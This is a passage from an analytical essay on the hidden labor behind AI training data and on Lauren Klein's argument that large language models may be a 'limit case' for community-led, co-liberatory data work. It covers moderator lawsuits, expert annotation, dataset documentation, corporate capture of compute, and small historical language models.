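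Legal action mostly challenges the separation between the contractor and its client. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators who had worked for Sama could sue Meta, whose content they had screened. Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, reports that more than a hundred former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of violating employees' basic rights, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). A formal notice is a demand that may lead to a lawsuit. Martial (2026), in *Workers' internationalism in action*, an article in a socialist magazine, puts the company's workforce at over 400,000.

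Most of this evidence comes from journalists, unions and campaigners, who are more likely to hear from workers with grievances than from contented ones. It shows that bad jobs exist in several countries, but not what a typical data worker earns.

### Expert annotators and AI-made data

At the other end of the market, AI companies now hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write test questions and grade a model's answers. Mercor, which recruits these experts, said in October 2025 that they earned more than $85 an hour on average, over forty times what the best-paid Kenyan screeners took home. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, has entered the same business. AI for Social Impact reports that Handshake's annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion later in the year. These figures are what clients pay Handshake,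 not what annotators earn.

A cardiologist who grades a model's answers about heart disease is annotating data, and nobody calls her unskilled. This weakens the claim that the field regards labeling as unskilled. But her fees support Klein and D'Ignazio's view that good labels can require deep expertise. They also suggest that buyers set pay partly by a worker's credentials and country. Many Mechanical Turk workers had degrees too, but their degrees did little for their pay. The cardiologist may be as unseen and uncredited as the Kenyan screener, but she has much less to complain about, so invisibility and lack of credit can't be the main problem with the screener's job.

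AI-made data is a bigger challenge. Klein and colleagues list the output of other AI models among the sources of today's training data, and models can also supply feedback for training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compared possible answers against a list of written principles. Its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness, though people still rated helpfulness.

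Models that rate text in place of people can spare workers from reading descriptions of abuse all day, but they can also take away those workers' income. A worker might reasonably object both to the job and to losing it. The models still depend on human work, because they learned from text and labels that people made earlier, but a company can reuse that work any number of times without hiring anyone. This weakens the claim that every advance in AI needs a new supply of hidden workers. The argument from justice also becomes less about wages for current work and more about what companies owe for past work. The argument from accuracy is less affected, since somebody still has to check whether the model's labels are right.

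### Whether visibility helps

*Data Feminism* treats making work visible as a step toward valuing it. Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss were more cautious in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*. They distinguished cases in which people see the product but not the worker, as with a cleaned house, from cases in which people see the worker but not the work. The podcast Talking About Organizations describes a third case from the article, in which both the worker and the work are out of sight. Star and Strauss accepted that visibility can bring legitimacy and rescue people from exploitation, but warned that it also creates opportunities for surveillance.

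D'Ignazio and Klein discuss the Atlas of Caregiving, a project that gave people looking after chronically ill relatives heart-rate monitors, motion sensors and body cameras that took a picture every fifteen minutes. Some participants said the results helped them recognize how much work they did. But few people would call it recognition if an employer required home health aides to wear the same equipment. A white paper from EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, and the National Institute for Workers' Rights documents employers using monitoring software and stores of worker data to identify and interfere with people who try to organize. The danger predates such software, and *Data Tactics in Worker Advocacy Research* draws on cases from twentieth-century American labor history to examine the risks of using data on workers' behalf.

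In paid data work, it matters who is visible to whom. In 2008 the information scholar Lilly Irani and her collaborators built Turkopticon, a tool that let workers on Mechanical Turk report unfair conditions and warn each other about bad tasks. It exposed employers while keeping workers anonymous. But the tool itself depended on the unpaid labor of volunteer moderators, who quit in 2018, writing that they were "all burned out".

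Data workers ask for visibility. Dachwitz reports that at the launch of Data Workers United, a worker from the United States said that data workers are the intelligence in AI yet invisible, and that people wrongly assume they are poorly educated. Many have signed confidentiality clauses that forbid them to talk about their work, which makes it hard to find colleagues with the same complaints and organize with them.

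Visibility to colleagues, public credit, pay and power are different things. Printing annotators' names in a paper costs a company almost nothing, and someone who spent months labeling descriptions of abuse may not want her name there. Higher pay costs the company more, but workers can lose it when the contract moves to another country. Works councils give employees a say in how management runs the workplace. Data workers and moderators in Germany have set them up at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus without the public having to learn their names.

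### Datasheets, archives and data essays

Most of the remedies that Klein and her co-authors recommend concern documentation. A datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, is a document of three to five pages that accompanies a dataset. It records how people collected and processed the data, what may be missing, who will maintain the dataset, and what legal or ethical problems it raises. The template also includes questions about who took part in the collection and how much they earned. This part does most for workers, because honest answers would show everyone who uses the labels what the annotators earned, but no one is required to answer.

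Eun Seo Jo and Gebru recommend that dataset makers learn from archivists. An archive usually has a written policy on what it collects and why, which its staff apply before material comes in. Makers of large training sets have more often taken whatever text they could get and filtered it afterwards. Adopting archival practice would therefore change the data as well as its description. It would also require trained people, whose work would be harder to dismiss as unskilled. But archival practice is slow, and a policy that suits a collection of abolitionist newspapers is difficult to apply to trillions of words from the web.

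Klein and colleagues also favor a newer form, the data essay, which describes a dataset's historical context, curation and limits at greater length. A datasheet makes it easy to compare many datasets on the same questions, while an essay can explain things that standard questions don't cover, such as why libraries kept one kind of newspaper and not another. Because academic essays have named authors, they also give curators a publication to list on their CVs, which the developers in Sambasivan's study said data work lacked, though this would do little for an annotator in Nairobi.

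Klein and colleagues write that the makers of training data have built up a "documentation debt", since they rarely disclose what the data contains or why they chose it. But they also say that documentation can't fix bias that comes from unequal power. Similarly, accurately recording a low wage in a datasheet doesn't raise it unless a buyer, a regulator or a union acts on the information.

Writing these documents is also data work, and *Data Feminism* finds a problem with each group that might do it. Users of data have deadlines and small budgets. Publishers of data have reasons to overstate its quality, or lack the means to check it. Librarians, journalists and nonprofits have the skills and fewer conflicts of interest, but they would need steady funding. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that good documentation will remain the exception until somebody pays for it.

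## Large language models and the question of who can control them

Large language models (LLMs) learn from huge amounts of text to predict and generate language. People can learn from good documentation what is in that text, but they still have no say over the model. Klein took up the question of control in a short 2022 essay, *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, written for a roundtable on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors warned about the harms of ever larger language models. Klein writes that Google fired Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell, and that the firings made her doubt how far the reforms she and D'Ignazio had called for in *Data Feminism* were possible.

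### What "limit case" means

Klein argued that people could turn data science against unjust systems if they built coalitions and paid attention to power. LLMs might be a limit case, an example so extreme that this claim fails, because they may be "simply too big, and too ethically, environmentally, and epistemologically compromised" for humanities scholars to accept. Klein said she had no definitive answer yet, but she offered three assertions she was sure of.

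Klein argues that "there is no outside of unequal power". Whoever has money and machines decides which data to collect, and so which questions researchers can study. The retailer Target could predict from purchases which customers were pregnant, but there was too little medical data to predict which of them might die in childbirth. Filtering the data doesn't remove the problem. One large collection of web pages excluded every page with a word from a list of obscenities, and so lost pages that criticized those words or tried to reclaim them.

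Klein also asserts that unequal power shapes all technologies. Her examples include topic modeling, which she had used on abolitionist newspapers. Jeffrey Binder traced the method to US intelligence agencies' need to scan foreign newswires. A compromised origin therefore can't be a sufficient reason to reject a tool, because she would then have had to reject topic modeling too.

LLMs stand out for how much their users depend on a few firms. On this point Klein relies on Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who described the "capture" of AI research. Whittaker argued that recent gains came mostly from running existing algorithms with far more data and computing power, which only large technology companies control. Academics who want to contribute on equal terms need those companies' data and machines, and often their money. Klein adds that decades of cuts to higher education have left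 universities poorly placed to refuse.

Her remaining assertion is that refusal is "a generative act", meaning that saying no can make room for something else.

### Co-liberation at scale

Klein measures LLMs against co-liberation, her and D'Ignazio's name for data work that the affected communities lead, fund, own and check. They contrast it with "data for good", in which experts do a project on a community's behalf. Her argument has roughly these steps:

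1. An LLM's abilities come largely from the size of its training data and the computing power behind it.
2. Only a few companies can afford these.
3. Those companies exist to make a profit, and are unlikely to let outsiders run a model's training or its budget.
4. So the communities that a model affects cannot lead the work, manage its money, own its data or properly check its results.
5. Co-liberation requires them to do all four, so it may be impossible with LLMs.

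*Data Feminism* lists seven features of co-liberation, and scale obstructs some of them more than others. Most of the reasons below are Klein's, though she doesn't discuss how data scientists should behave.

| Feature of co-liberation | Does scale obstruct it? |
|---|---|
| Members of minoritized groups lead | Yes; training needs computers that they don't control |
| They manage the money | Yes; a company is unlikely to hand over so large a budget |
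| The community owns and governs the data | Probably; one community may not have enough text |
| The community checks results against what it knows | Partly; members can judge answers but not see how the model produced them |
| Data scientists act as guides, not stars | No |
| The project passes on skills | Partly; company staff can teach, but their employer has its own interests |
| The project builds solidarity | Partly; this work is slow and local |

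The clearest obstacles are in training a new model. A tenants' group that runs an already trained model on its own eviction records can lead that project, pay for it and own the records, but it has no say in what the model learned beforehand.

### Two kinds of refusal

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI. She and Gebru audited three commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs and found high error rates for women, especially dark-skinned women. Buolamwini called for a ban on facial recognition, rather than the obvious remedy of training the programs on more varied photographs, because, as Klein explains, better software would probably mean more policing and surveillance of Black and brown people.

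Klein's other example is ml5.js, a free library for machine learning in web browsers. In October 2021 its developers found racial slurs in the sample word model they had based their documentation on. They removed the model until they could train another, even though, by Klein's account, this left the whole library unusable.

These refusals differ in their reasons and their likely effects. Buolamwini objected to what people would do with the software, so a better dataset would not have satisfied her. The ml5.js developers meant to repair the fault they objected to, and they could switch off their own tool, whereas a ban on facial recognition needs lawmakers. A literature professor who refuses to use an LLM is in a weaker position than either, since the company loses only one customer. Klein partly anticipates this problem by saying that refusal works best alongside action or a renewed commitment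 to values. One of her examples of such action is DAIR, the institute Gebru founded so that researchers could take part while staying in their communities.

Klein returned to the subject with seven co-authors in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, released in 2025 and revised in January 2026. The paper puts more emphasis than before on taking part in AI research. Klein and her co-authors call their eight claims "bridges and not walls", though they still want researchers to resist harmful systems. They argue that bigger models are not always better, that openness is not an easy fix and that limited access to computing power enables corporate capture.

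### Resources or insight?

Klein and colleagues make a stronger version of Whittaker's point about capture. They accept that recent models are qualitatively different from earlier ones, but say growth was driven mostly by concentrated resources and "not by new insights". They add that the cost of minimal gains is now growing exponentially.

This understates how much methods have improved. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that better algorithms or data cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two by training small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those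 gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under a doubling every year. That is slower than Epoch AI's estimate, but none of the gain came from buying more machines. The large contribution from data also fits Klein's view that curation deserves more respect, though Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for larger models.

Newer evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

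loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(each token, given the ones before it)

so a model that gives the actual next token a higher probability has a lower loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

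Those gains are hard to call minimal, but a graph of loss against time doesn't show what caused the fall. One undramatic explanation, which gw (2026) offers in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and ran larger training jobs. On that account, the acceleration came from both insight and resources.

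The earlier, flatter part of the curve is harder to reconcile with the argument Klein and her co-authors make. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Those methods were new, although they also needed plenty of computing power. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stages. The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artifact of the small amount of text on which the company tested its models.

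Klein has a good reply, which is that insight and resources are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Patel and Han similarly think model research mattered most for making larger amounts of computing power usable. So a university that discovers such a method may gain much less from it than a company with enough machines.

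The case for capture doesn't depend on the claim about insight. A company with machines and unpublished methods is harder to catch up with than one with machines alone. Even METR could analyze OpenAI's progress only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures.

### Whether larger models suit historians

"Bigger models are not always better" can be a claim about performance or about suitability for a particular kind of research. The claim about performance has held up poorly. Klein and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which more data, parameters and computing power didn't always make answers more accurate. But by November 2026 the historian Mark Humphries had reported, in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), that a leading commercial model could research an open historical problem from end to end and form its own hypotheses. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical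 research*, expects groups of historians working with such models to make numerous advances, which he says was not the case a year earlier.

Representing how people of a period wrote and thought is a different task. A model trained on the whole web has absorbed text about what happened after the nineteenth century, and prompting it to ignore that text doesn't work well. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading models to write as people of the past gave convincing results. Further training on period prose improved the style, but the results were still inadequate for most historical research.

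In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test using English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Small models trained only on historical text did best on one measure, the probability they assigned to the right answers. Commercial models were better at writing answers freely, though no model was fully persuasive.

Researchers may have a clearer reason to train their own models when they run counterfactual experiments, which explore how literature would have differed if, say, an influential group of books had never existed. According to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), current methods for removing knowledge from a trained model work mainly on separate facts. They don't remove a style that has spread through thousands of other books, so a researcher may have to train a new model on chosen texts.

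Breen says the models are best at solving historical mysteries when experts have already identified the problem, the sources are digitized and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the answer. Whether Mary Ann Shadd used her newspaper to build a community is not that kind of question. No model can recover testimony that enslaved people never had the chance to write down, either. Klein adopts the historian Jessica Marie Johnson's term "null values" for the spaces that scholars should hold open for such people, and she and her co-authors warn against filling them with fabricated text.

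### Models from outside the large companies

In 2022 Klein worried that even historical models needed so much text that they ignored historical periods. Her example was MacBERTh, a model trained on English from 1450 to 1950. GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914, shows that a narrower span is possible, though it performs poorly.

Several larger models followed in 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from universities, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They released the model and everything they used to make it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on no text from after 1930. In an early test using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events,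 those of events after the cutoff were more surprising to the model, as expected. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 340 million parameters, trained on pre-1900 text for about $80. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* project also aims to train open models on cultural heritage data.

These projects refute the claim that only large firms can build language models, but not the narrower claim that only large firms can build the most capable ones. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Patel and Han suggest that the leading companies' models are trained on hundreds of trillions, or nearly a thousand times as many. Klein could fairly reply that she was writing about LLMs "defined as they are by their size and scale". Her argument then holds, but it applies to fewer cases, because a community that needs a model of its own newspapers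 may not need a very large one.

She could also point out that small projects still depend on large companies. Constantin rented computers for the main training run and wrote the code with help from existing LLMs. But almost all computing involves such dependence, as Klein's own assertion about technology implies, so it is a weaker reason to treat LLMs as a special case.

Old text also makes independent models easier to build because most of it is out of copyright and its writers are dead. But whatever the archive excluded is also missing from the training data, no matter who trains the model.

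### Openness and community control

The power to build a model is separate from the power to govern it. When a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters. A community group can then run the model on its own machines and adapt it without sending private records to the company. One project that Klein and colleagues describe adapts a model called SEA-LION to transcribe a century of Malay-language newspapers. But the people who adapt a model didn't choose its original training data, often can't inspect that data, and have no rights over the next version.

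Openness can also take control away from a community. Fan fiction writers expect some privacy within their community even though they publish on the open web, where anyone can copy their stories into a dataset without their knowledge. Klein and colleagues therefore suggest asking whose knowledge a model represents and whether its makers have permission to use that knowledge.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows that a community can govern a language model and own and govern the data behind it. Its Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License keeps its model and training data under Māori authority (*kaitiakitanga* means guardianship). Because the license restricts access, it serves co-liberation better than full openness would. The Data Science Law Lab has written licenses that similarly let African language communities decide how others may use their data. A license has limits, though,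 because the community has to notice violations and be able to afford to act on them.

Klein's best reply concerns the models that communities don't own. Māori speakers with their own language model still can't influence a commercial chatbot that handles their language badly, and a tenants' group with its own model may still face a landlord who uses someone else's to screen applicants. People need some power over the systems that others use on them, and they will usually need laws, regulators or unions to get it. Small models don't answer this part of the limit-case argument.

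### Credit and money for humanities research

Klein and her colleagues end with a worry about their own work. AI researchers increasingly borrow ideas from the humanities, but the departments that produce those ideas have less money, heavier teaching loads and lower pay than technical ones. Klein and her colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò calls "elite capture", in which powerful people praise a group's contributions while taking control of the resources it needs. They want humanities scholars to join projects at the start, be co-authors, receive funding for their time and students, and share leadership.

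This resembles the uncredited work of typists and annotators, but a professor whose theory goes uncited is still paid and still publishes under their own name. The evidence is also thin, because the authors rely largely on long experience of the field and do not count how often AI papers borrow humanities ideas without citing them. Some recent projects do better. The literary scholar Ted Underwood led *Chronologic*, and the team behind the 1913 model includes a researcher from Oxford's Centre for Economic and Social History.

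Klein and colleagues want humanities funding written into corporate grants as well as other sponsored research, and Breen wants AI companies to pay for historical work. Either proposal would give scholars more resources, but it would also increase the dependence on company money that Whittaker warned about, which could make capture worse.

Klein's own recent funding comes from a foundation. According to Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026), she leads the new grant and will guide data science students in training a large historical language model, so she evidently doesn't reject all such models. The network she directs has also given more than $150,000 to community projects, including one where the Housing Justice League helped create datasets of unlawful evictions. Funding these projects comes closer to co-liberation than most academic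 AI research does, but the main grants, $1.3 million in 2023 and $1.8 million now, went to a university.
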